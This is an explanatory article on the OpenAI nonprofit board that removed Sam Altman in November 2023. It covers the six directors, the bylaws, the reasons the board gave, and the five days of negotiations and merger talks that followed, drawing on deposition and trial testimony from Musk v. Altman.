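# The OpenAI board that fired Sam Altman in November 2023

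## Who were the six directors, and what power did they hold?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began as a charity, and in 2023 a charity still controlled it. On 17 November 2023 the charity's board announced that it had removed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

Six people sat on the board when it voted. Altman, board chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever ran the company. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not work for OpenAI, and witnesses call them the outside or independent directors. Sutskever sided with them, which made four votes to remove Altman. Much of the detail about how the directors dealt with one another became public through Musk v. Altman, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company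 and its leaders. Lawyers in that case questioned several of the directors under oath in 2025.

### A charity in charge of a company

The founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware in December 2015. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said they had thought a public charity was the best way to pursue their mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The founding certificate, which California's charity registry holds with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), describes a corporation "not organized for the private gain of any person". The corporation has no stock, so it has no shareholders to elect or remove directors.

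Money soon became a problem. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a trial exhibit, a 2017 note of a meeting with Brockman and Sutskever, who hoped to raise well over $100 million and feared that a data centre alone would use that up. In 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit subsidiary, which could take investors' money but limited what they could earn on it. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers put Microsoft's cap at twenty times its first $1 billion. The cap on the $10 billion that Microsoft committed in 2023 started at six times the investment and rose by 20% a year. Under the 2023 terms, Microsoft would receive 49% of the profits and the charity 2% until outside investors had collected returns of $261 billion in total.

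The charity therefore had a thin and distant claim on the profits, but it kept control. Fortune (2023) reviewed a map of the corporate structure and reported that the nonprofit had full governance rights over a holding company that employees and investors owned. Microsoft had invested billions but had no seat on the nonprofit board, and the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* said the board did not need to give major investors a say. ProPublica's tax data show that the charity took in $44,485 in 2022 and had net assets of about $18.6 million, while the business below it had a reported value of $80 billion by the time of the firing.

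Directors of an ordinary company look after its shareholders. OpenAI's charter instead gave the nonprofit board a duty to "humanity", according to *Non-profit motives* (The Economist, November 2023). The same article reported that the directors decided when the company had reached AGI. This gave them commercial power, at least on paper, because Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point. Altman presented the arrangement as a safeguard against himself, telling Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) recalled the remark after the board's attempt to remove him had failed.

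### The rule on removing a director

OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016 treat the directors as the charity's "members", the body that elects the board in many nonprofits, although the founding certificate has a clause providing for no members. Only the members can elect a director, and a director may be "removed at any time by the members with or without cause".

The directors could vote at a meeting or act in writing without one. A meeting required notice to every director, 48 hours if given by email or telephone. Written action required no advance notice to anyone, but a majority of all directors had to sign.

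Dismissing a chief executive was separate from removing a director. The board could remove officers with or without cause, but to act as a board, the directors needed either a meeting or the written consent of every director. Together, these clauses gave a majority a way to act in secret. It could sign a document removing Altman from the board, and the remaining directors could then dismiss him as chief executive. But if Brockman was still a director, they would need his signature or have to give him notice of a meeting. A majority that wanted to surprise Altman therefore had a procedural reason to remove Brockman from the board too.

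This is the 2016 text. It allows no more than seven directors, and OpenAI had eight by 2019, so the members must have amended at least part of it. The central rule seems to have lasted. According to The Economist's article, a majority of directors could add or remove board members in November 2023. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, also said that until October 2025 a simple majority of the nonprofit board could fire the chief executive.

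### The six

**Sam Altman** had served the longest. The registration form California received in August 2017 lists three directors: Altman, Musk and Christopher Clark, then the charity's president. Altman was chief executive by 2019 and still held the job in 2023. He sat on the board as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI, but the outside directors began to question that status when they learned that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund.

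**Greg Brockman**, another co-founder, does not appear on the 2017 form. He was chairman and chief technology officer by 2019, and chairman and president in 2023. He worked closely with Altman and had money at stake. Musk's side asked him in a deposition, which Heath quotes, about a diary entry in which he had wondered what would take him to $1 billion. Brockman answered that the mission came first and that the money "definitely mattered" as a second consideration. He accepted that his net worth had since passed $1 billion, at least on paper.

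**Ilya Sutskever** was a co-founder too, and joined the board between the 2017 form and the 2019 restructuring. He led OpenAI's research as chief scientist and held a large vested stake in the company, so Fortune's statement that no director could have a financial interest cannot be right. Under the looser rule that TechCrunch reported in 2019, a minority of directors could hold stakes, but only directors without one could vote when investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

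Sutskever had doubts about Altman as early as 2017. That September, during a negotiation over who would control a planned for-profit company, he and Brockman emailed Altman that they had not "been able to fully trust your judgements" and did not understand why he cared so much about the title of chief executive. The email is in The Verge's exhibit list. Sutskever and Brockman were on opposite sides when the board fired Altman six years later.

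**Adam D'Angelo** joined the board in 2018. He co-founded and runs Quora, a question-and-answer site. Quora's chatbot service, Poe, gives users access to language models from several companies, including OpenAI and its competitors, so D'Angelo was a customer of the company he oversaw and, in a loose sense, a rival. Toner testified that D'Angelo became more engaged as a director after OpenAI showed the board GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, because the technology seemed to be advancing.

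**Tasha McCauley** joined in November 2018, and OpenAI listed her and D'Angelo among its non-employee directors when it announced its capped-profit subsidiary the next year. She had worked as a technology entrepreneur and had a position at RAND, the policy research institute. She had also served with organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and has put a lot of money into reducing risks from AI.

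**Helen Toner** was the newest of the six directors. OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment on 8 September 2021, when she was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group on technology and national security. She was still at Georgetown in 2023. Altman welcomed her emphasis on safety, and Brockman praised her thinking about the long-term risks of AI.

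Before CSET, Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever about its links to a rival AI company, Anthropic, in October 2025, according to the transcript of the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever* (2025). Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, who runs Anthropic with her brother Dario. Sutskever agreed about the marriage and the siblings, but had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's time at Open Philanthropy.

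This is weak evidence of a conflict of interest. It rests on the marriage of a former employer's co-founder, and OpenAI almost certainly knew about Karnofsky, who sat on its board in 2019. A paper Toner co-wrote in October 2023, which Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, gave the link some force.

None of the three outside directors was paid for the role, according to 2023 tax data on ProPublica's site. They also seem to have spent little time around the company. Sutskever testified that before the discussions about Altman, he had dealt with Toner "not too frequently" in 2023 and had not dealt with McCauley frequently either. He said he saw McCauley at OpenAI's premises about as often as the board met.

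### From nine directors to six

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. The three who left before November were Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI; Shivon Zilis, a former chief of staff to Musk and the mother of several of his children; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas. The board had not replaced any of them by November.

Hoffman and Zilis had growing conflicts of interest. Hoffman had co-founded Inflection, a competing AI company, and Sutskever wrote in an October 2022 exchange, reproduced by Heath, that he felt "betrayed". Altman thought Hoffman had been careless, but also "generally a good board member" who had supported OpenAI when nobody else would. Zilis's conflict involved Musk, who was starting his own AI company. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyers portrayed her as his ally inside the organisation. California Insider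 reported that she replied "Certainly not" when asked whether passing him information had been part of her job as a director. Hurd ran for the Republican presidential nomination in 2023.

These departures changed which votes were needed to remove Altman. With nine directors, a majority was five, so Sutskever and the three outside directors would also have needed Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd. With six directors, a majority was four. Altman and Brockman could be expected to vote no, so all four of the others had to vote yes. Losing one would have produced a three-three tie and kept Altman in his job. Under the 2016 bylaws, four directors made a quorum at a meeting and a majority of those present could act, so three votes could have been enough. But Altman and Brockman would have received notice of any meeting and could have attended to vote no.

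Sutskever confirmed under oath a sentence that Eddy read him from a Wall Street Journal article, which said he had been waiting for a moment when the board's dynamics would allow Altman to be replaced. He said the dynamics he had in mind were "that the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". He remembered this coming about with a run of rapid departures, but could not recall who had left or why.

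Sutskever resisted the word "planning", since removal had not been feasible before then, but he said he had been considering it for "at least a year". He was therefore considering Altman's removal by the autumn of 2022, when the board still had nine members and several of the incidents that the directors later gave as reasons had not yet happened. He spoke only for himself, so his answer is not evidence that the outside directors had been considering it for that long.

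### The fights over seats

The board was so evenly balanced that any arrival or departure could decide Altman's future. The extracts Heath published from Toner's 2025 deposition are the main source for three disputes over board seats in 2023.

In April Altman emailed the board, suggesting that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he should probably step down. Toner testified that this surprised her, because the directors had already discussed at length what sort of conflict would disqualify someone. They had settled on close involvement with a company that trained its own advanced language models in competition with OpenAI. Quora did not train such models; Poe ran on other companies' models. When she pointed this out, Brockman instead said that D'Angelo's being both a customer and a director was making communication inside the company difficult.

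Toner then spoke to Altman by phone, and they agreed that he should first raise the problem with D'Angelo. She later learned that Altman had either never had the conversation or had used it only to say that he disliked Poe's use of Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove a director who had begun to supervise the company more actively. That is her interpretation, and the reasons they gave at the time had some basis, since a director who buys from the company he governs does have a kind of conflict of interest, even if it fell short of the standard the board had set.

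If D'Angelo had left, the board could still have fired Altman, because Sutskever, McCauley and Toner would have held three of the five remaining votes. If a friend of Altman's had then taken the empty seat, those three would have held only three of six votes, one short of a majority.

The second dispute was about filling the vacancies. The candidates included Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, all known for work on AI safety. Toner accepted a lawyer's description of Altman as "dragging his feet" and said he had contributed significantly to a deadlock over adding a safety expert. She recalled that the people he proposed generally had "more of a commercial startup background".

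One candidate for the board was Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive. McCauley testified that D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor and that, as best she could remember, Taylor had raised a concern about conflicts of interest because he had known Altman for a very long time. She also said the failure to add independent members and a safety expert had "exacerbated our concerns" about Altman.

Electing a director took a majority, as did removing one, so the three outside directors could not break the deadlock alone. Two new allies could have protected Altman, because removing him from a board of eight would have taken five votes, one more than the four cast against him. One ally would not have been enough, since four votes are still a majority on a board of seven. It is unknown whether he thought about it this way, and he had ordinary reasons to want directors with commercial experience, since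 OpenAI's product had just become a worldwide success. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, did later appoint safety specialists, adding Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University in August 2024 (OpenAI, 2024) and Christiano in September 2026.

The third dispute involved Hurd. Toner testified that Altman proposed giving him a campaign contribution of, she believed, several hundred thousand dollars while still expecting him to return to the board. As best she recalled, the money was to come from Altman personally. She, McCauley and D'Angelo told Altman it seemed very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. Heath's introduction to this passage mistakenly describes Hurd as a sitting congressman in talks to join the board. OpenAI (2021) announced his appointment in May 2021, after he had left Congress.

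No money changed hands, and Toner did not claim to know whether Altman had mentioned the offer to Hurd. She objected that Altman had considered it at all. A director whose campaign the chief executive had helped fund would have had a conflict of interest when voting on whether to remove that executive, and she took the proposal as a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence". Heath's article includes no response from Altman or Brockman to Toner's account of any of the three disputes.

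## Why did four of them decide to remove Altman?

The directors gave one public reason for removing Altman, which was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board in doing its job. Their statement, which Fortune (2023) reported the next day, included no examples.

Toner explained the decision in a sworn video deposition that the jury in Musk v. Altman watched in May 2026. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quote her as saying there was "no one single cause". The directors had discussed among themselves "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight.

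This could be grounds for removing a chief executive partly because the nonprofit board depended on the company's leaders for information. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified in her deposition that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe what Altman told them.

The most specific list of incidents comes from the part of McCauley's deposition that Heath published. A lawyer read out six, and she agreed that each had contributed to her decision. She was mostly agreeing to the lawyer's wording, so her answers are better evidence of what influenced her than of what happened. One of the six incidents was the failure to add a safety expert to the board, a deadlock all the directors had seen firsthand. The other five need more explanation, as does Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which Toner raised in her own deposition.

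Altman has answered mostly in general terms. He testified that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and that he felt "badly for the misunderstandings" with the board (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

### Three disputes about safety reviews

OpenAI and Microsoft's joint deployment safety board reviewed models before release. In winter 2022, Altman told the directors that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account is from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a 2025 book excerpt by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed dozens of insiders. McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman had presented all three as approved. The published accounts do not reproduce the approval records that would settle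 the question.

In the next incident, Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the deployment safety board had evaluated the model. McCauley complained that Altman did not tell the directors. She found out when an employee took her aside as she left a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in a 2026 New Yorker investigation, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*.

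McCauley knew firsthand that Altman had not told her about the test, but she could not know firsthand how much he knew about it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that the model did not pose a huge risk, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She thought the company should have followed its process anyway, to set a precedent for more powerful systems.

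The allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, has a better-placed witness in Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. She testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the deployment safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. "What Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing," she said. When a lawyer asked if Altman had told her the truth, she answered "No". Peters (2026) reported this testimony in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, and *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* cites the New Yorker for the model's name. McCauley knew of the episode only from screenshots.

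Murati knew what Altman and Kwon had each told her, but she did not testify to hearing what Kwon had told Altman. A misunderstanding between the two men could in principle explain why their accounts differed, and Kwon is the person who could rule that out.

GPT-4 Turbo does seem to have had its review. Murati testified that she made sure it went through the deployment safety board, to be safe. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo nevertheless asked David Schizer, his expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released the model without one. Piedmont Exedra reported that Schizer said no board could accept such conduct, but his opinion depends on an assumption that Murati's sworn account contradicts. Her evidence supports the narrower charge that Altman made a false statement to a senior colleague, who caught it before it affected the release.

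### ChatGPT and the Startup Fund

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board in advance. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter, which is consistent with what she had said publicly two years earlier (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the "entire board" had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports both testimonies from the courtroom. Zilis has close ties to Musk, but she agrees with Toner and McCauley on this point.

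Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the firing, responded in The Economist in May 2024 to the complaint that Altman hadn't told the board about ChatGPT before its release. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This makes the failure to tell the board look more like neglect than concealment, since few people expected ChatGPT to become a sensation. But Toner objected to the habit of leaving directors uninformed, which she took as a sign that Altman had little interest in helping them supervise the company.

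The $175 million Startup Fund troubled the outside directors for a different reason. They had not known that Altman owned it. According to the extracts of Toner's deposition that Heath published, the discovery began at a dinner where founders and investors asked D'Angelo how the fund worked. D'Angelo emailed the board and some executives, and the replies revealed Altman's ownership. Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, dates the first discovery to the summer of 2023 and describes months of obfuscation before the directors had their answer.

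OpenAI was contributing to the fund, and its engineers were giving time and expertise to the companies it invested in. The directors asked whether this was fair to OpenAI's investors, who might not share in the benefit. They also objected that Altman, supposedly a director without a financial interest, had not disclosed his position.

Altman answered this complaint at trial by saying that he had never received any money from the fund. He said he had temporarily served as its general partner, the party that manages a fund, because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity and anyone else would have faced "adverse tax consequences". If that is true, Toner's phrase "financial stake" overstates what he stood to gain. But it does not explain why the directors were not told about his role in the fund, which they needed to know to judge whether he had a conflict of interest.

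Farrow and Marantz reported that Altman made another private arrangement when he became chief executive, promising Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if they both asked him to. The board was later alarmed to learn of the pact, although Sutskever, one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, had known about it from the start. All three men confirmed it, but Brockman called it informal and "purely altruistic".

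### Toner's paper and the effort to remove her

In October 2023 Toner, then an OpenAI director, and two co-authors published a CSET paper on how governments and AI companies can make their promises credible. They gave Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, credit for holding back its chatbot, Claude, and contrasted this restraint with the corner-cutting they thought ChatGPT's release had encouraged among competitors.

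Sutskever, like Altman, objected to Toner's article. He testified in his October 2025 deposition that he found it "a strange article" and thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member. He and Altman discussed asking Toner to leave the board, and Sutskever said he had supported the idea "at least at one point." Companies often expect directors to keep such criticism private, so wanting her to leave was not in itself misconduct.

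Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12* (2025) summarises Hagey's reporting that Altman, while trying to remove Toner from the board, told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave. McCauley had not said this, and she confirmed under oath that the misrepresentation was one of her reasons for removing Altman. With Altman, Brockman and Sutskever in favour, McCauley would have supplied the fourth vote needed to remove Toner.

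Mowshowitz considers this enough on its own to justify firing a chief executive. The evidence comes from Sutskever, who heard the claim, and McCauley, who knew whether it was true, but both voted to remove Altman. In the published part of his deposition, Sutskever could not remember the specifics of his conversation with Altman about Toner. Charles Duhigg of the New Yorker reported in December 2023 that, according to a person familiar with Altman's view, Altman admitted he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but denied trying to manipulate the board.

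### From complaints to a memo

Murati's complaints were more than a year old by then. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently gave to Altman, she wrote that constant panic over projects, people and goals "generates chaos and churn". She asked him to bring his concerns to her directly so she would not hear them from others. Field (2026) describes the document in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* and quotes Murati's testimony that her criticisms were "completely management related".

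Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's account, Altman promised each of them control over the direction of research, and Sutskever then began looking for a way to replace Altman.

In autumn 2023 Sutskever called Toner, which he rarely did, and suggested that she talk to Murati. Murati told Toner that Altman had brought a human resources representative to his one-to-one meetings with Murati for weeks, until she promised not to share certain information with the board. Sutskever told Toner only afterwards that he had similar concerns. Al-Sibai takes this sequence from Hagey's excerpt, and it fits Toner's testimony that Sutskever's approach was the starting point.

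Sutskever then talked to all three outside directors, and they asked him for evidence. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who asked if he had screenshots, but it could have come from all three together. The result was the Sutskever memo, whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever testified that he wanted the directors to know about this conduct and thought the appropriate response was "termination".

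Sutskever sent the memo only to the outside directors, in a self-deleting email, because he was worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". According to Al-Sibai, the other directors told Sutskever they had worried that he might be a spy sent to test their loyalty.

It is unclear how long Sutskever spent gathering evidence. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported his testimony that he had gathered it for the board for about a year. In his deposition, he had said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and that the directors asked for screenshots after they had begun discussing the matter with him. He may have started collecting evidence before they asked, or Reuters may have conflated the time he spent considering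 the removal with the time he spent gathering evidence. Reuters also reported his testimony that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time".

Reports also differ on how many pages Sutskever sent. The memo about Altman, which Musk's lawyers showed him at his deposition, has 52 pages. Farrow and Marantz reported about seventy pages on Altman and Brockman. Sutskever testified that he also sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman, so the larger figure probably covers both documents. Musk's lawyers did not have the Brockman memo when they questioned him, although his own lawyers had a copy.

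### How much of the evidence was second-hand?

Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked him what he had done to check the claims they supported. He had written, for example, that Altman had been "pushed out" of Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was repeating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham has since disputed the New Yorker's account of how Altman left.

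Relying on Murati's account, Sutskever also wrote that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. He did not ask Brockman about this, and told Eddy, "it didn't occur to me". He also did not speak to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, and did not know whether that model had gone through the deployment safety board. In the memo he suggested colleagues the directors might want to interview, but he did not know whether anyone had followed up and could not recall discussing it with them.

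He told Eddy that he had "fully believed" Murati and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He was criticizing his own method, and he did not withdraw the accusations. When Eddy asked if he had learned facts that changed his view, he said no. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, which is a reason for some caution about any answer that helps it.

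Even where Sutskever had first-hand knowledge, it is debatable whether he was describing lies. Altman may have given him and Pachocki conflicting assurances because he wanted to please both. Murati similarly complained that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz, who called the material "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" but found no single item in it damning by itself.

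Murati's testimony partly makes up for this weakness. The directors had acted on her untested account of GPT-4 Turbo, which she later repeated under oath. She now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, which could give her a motive to damage Altman. But she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023, so her testimony does not look like simply an attempt to harm him. She cannot confirm the claim about Y Combinator, because she had only heard it from someone else.

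The outside directors also knew a good deal without her. They had been through the deadlock over new members and had received no warning about ChatGPT. Toner had found out about the GPT-4 approvals, an employee had told McCauley about India, and D'Angelo had uncovered the ownership of the Startup Fund by asking questions. Of the incidents on McCauley's list, only the one involving GPT-4 Turbo depended on the screenshots.

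However, several of these episodes were many months old by November 2023, and the outside directors had not fired Altman over them. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns materially advanced the board's own. Two of Altman's closest colleagues had confirmed what the directors suspected, and one of them, Sutskever, provided the fourth vote. The unchecked material therefore probably affected the decision, even though most of the directors' own complaints did not depend on it.

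### The explanations people gave in 2023

Because the directors gave no examples, outsiders speculated about why they had fired Altman. Reuters reported that week that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery called Q*, a system that could solve some school-level mathematics problems and that some staff saw as a possible step towards AGI. Q* is not among the reasons that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever reportedly gave under oath.

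Another theory was that the directors objected to Altman's efforts to raise money for a company that would make AI chips. This is more plausible, because McCauley testified that they were worried about potential conflicts of interest he had not disclosed. Zilis, who had left the board before the vote, testified to a similar concern about a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had both invested. Altman said he recused himself from such deals. But the chip venture is not one of McCauley's six incidents, and the fund is a better-documented source of the directors' worries about conflicts.

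In the sworn accounts, the directors described a loss of trust in Altman. Many people assumed that they thought he was developing AI too fast, but none of them is reported to have said that they were trying to stop a particular product or research project. To that extent, the accounts support Mowshowitz, who calls the idea that the firing was about AI safety a false narrative, spread largely by Altman's allies.

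Safety was still a large part of why they cared. Three of McCauley's six incidents were about safety reviews, and a fourth was about a safety expert for the board. Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever had raised alarms about Altman's inattention to the risks of AI. According to Farrow and Marantz, Sutskever concluded that Altman's conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". McCauley testified that the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", and by then she doubted that the board could rely on Altman to tell it what the company was doing.

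## How was Altman removed, and why was he back within five days?

On Thursday 16 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document ending Altman's employment and making Murati interim chief executive, as Field reported from the trial evidence. If the 2016 bylaws still applied, dismissing him in writing also required removing him and Brockman from the board.

The four directors told almost nobody in advance. Brockman wrote on X the next day that Murati had known by Thursday night. Microsoft got very little notice. Toner testified that the directors had no input from Microsoft, other investors or customers. According to Robertson and colleagues, they also did not hear Altman's or Brockman's side or pull either man's personnel file.

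Altman spent Thursday at an international economic summit in San Francisco. At noon Pacific time on Friday, he joined a Google Meet call and found the board waiting, according to *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023). In testimony that Robertson and colleagues reported, he said the directors would tell him only that he had not been consistently candid, and that they were not going to get into why. He recalled warning them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and saying, "If this is the decision, this is a terrible way to execute it." He said they answered that it was too late to stop the post.

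Sutskever called Brockman less than half an hour after Altman's call began. Brockman learned that Altman had been fired and that he himself had been removed from the board, although the directors wanted him to stay as president. The public statement appeared at about the same time.

Brockman resigned within hours. Three researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, also resigned. Brockman testified that the firing was "wrongly conceived, wrongly executed" and that he had expected to start a new AI company with Altman, Lopatto reported from the courtroom.

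Sutskever defended the decision at a staff meeting that day and denied that it was a hostile takeover. He misjudged how employees would react, and said in his 2025 deposition that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". He also called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. At trial he added that the directors had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

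### The weekend negotiations

Altman went to Brockman's house after the firing, and by Saturday he was talking to directors about coming back. He testified that he was still very angry and thought he would have to "clean up a mess I didn't make", but that he would return under different conditions. The main condition was a new board. Farrow and Marantz reported that he insisted several times that everyone who had supported his removal should resign.

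The Verge reported on Saturday that the directors had agreed in principle to step down and let Altman return, but had then missed a deadline for doing so. Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Bloomberg reported that Murati, whom the directors had just put in charge, was pressing for a new board, as were Kwon and Lightcap.

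Murati had been an important source for the case against Altman, but she testified that the board's process for firing him was not transparent and could not be trusted. Robertson and colleagues reported that she believed OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and wanted him back. In testimony that Field quotes, Toner criticised Murati for "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realising "that she was the wind". Toner said Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and did not see that her own support would help do that.

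Murati thought the directors had to justify the firing, and they thought she could help by telling her staff what she had told the board. According to Toner, Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in doing that.

Microsoft also lost confidence in the board because the directors were reluctant to give reasons. Nadella testified that they never gave him details about why they had fired Altman, and that the board was "sort of amateur city as far as I was concerned", according to Robertson and colleagues. He suspected "jealousies", Courthouse News reported. A business partner could not tell from the phrase "not consistently candid" whether Altman had committed a crime, hidden a conflict of interest or annoyed his colleagues, though Musk's lawyer suggested that the phrase was reason enough.

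On Sunday the board issued a second statement, which said it "firmly stands by its decision" and again blamed Altman's lack of transparency, but still gave no examples. Murati told Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently meaning the statement.

The trial exhibits include 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours from Sunday into Monday. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree to a "configuration", presumably of a new board, but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it did not work. He asked Murati whether things were going in a good or bad direction, because Nadella and others were anxious. She replied "Directionally very bad" and "Sam this is very bad." Jurors saw the exchange, which Fortune (2026) reported had inspired many memes.

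Altman offered to "just walk away if that helps". Murati told him that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons and the issues with you". If so, they explained themselves to her in private but would not do so to Altman or Nadella. Altman asked why, then, they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", which fits the report of an agreement in principle. Murati wrote back that they wanted a new chief executive in place that night, and that the job would go to a "rando twitch guy", not to her.

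This was Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Field puts the exchange at about 2.30 on Monday morning, but the board appointed Shear on Sunday 19 November, San Francisco time. The timestamp may be in universal time. That would put the exchange at 6.30 on Sunday evening in California, which would fit Murati's description of the appointment as still to come.

Before the board appointed Shear, Nat Friedman, who had run the software site GitHub, and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI had reportedly turned the job down. Shear said he would have the firing investigated and denied that a specific disagreement over safety was behind it. Dozens of employees announced that they were leaving in response to his appointment.

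### The talks with Anthropic

The directors also considered a merger with Anthropic, which Dario and Daniela Amodei had founded after leaving OpenAI. Sutskever gave the fullest account in his October 2025 deposition. He said that on Saturday or Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The board then held a call with the Amodeis and at least one other person from Anthropic. Anthropic's representatives expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever could not identify the obstacles, but said the talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began.

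Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the idea of merging OpenAI with another company. He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", especially Toner. At trial, he said more mildly that he was "not excited" about a merger, Reuters reported.

When the deposition came out, Toner publicly disputed this, writing that she had not made the call with Anthropic happen and that she disagreed with Sutskever's recollection that the other directors supported a merger. Sutskever had testified that he did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition* quotes her reply but wrongly states that he identified her as the person who suggested the merger.

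The main disagreement is about how much support the idea had. In her sworn deposition, Toner said the directors had discussed both a merger and making Dario Amodei chief executive, and that she thought it was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". A colleague who hated the idea could easily have taken that as support. No reported vote shows where McCauley and D'Angelo stood.

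Press reports that week said Anthropic's Amodei had declined to negotiate. Those reports and Sutskever's account could both be true if Anthropic was interested at first and then backed out over the obstacles, but the reports suggest the company was less interested than Sutskever described.

Merging with a competitor in response to a management crisis was less strange for OpenAI than it would be for an ordinary company. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does. The directors had not declared that this condition applied, but the charter did not treat OpenAI's survival as an independent company as an end in itself.

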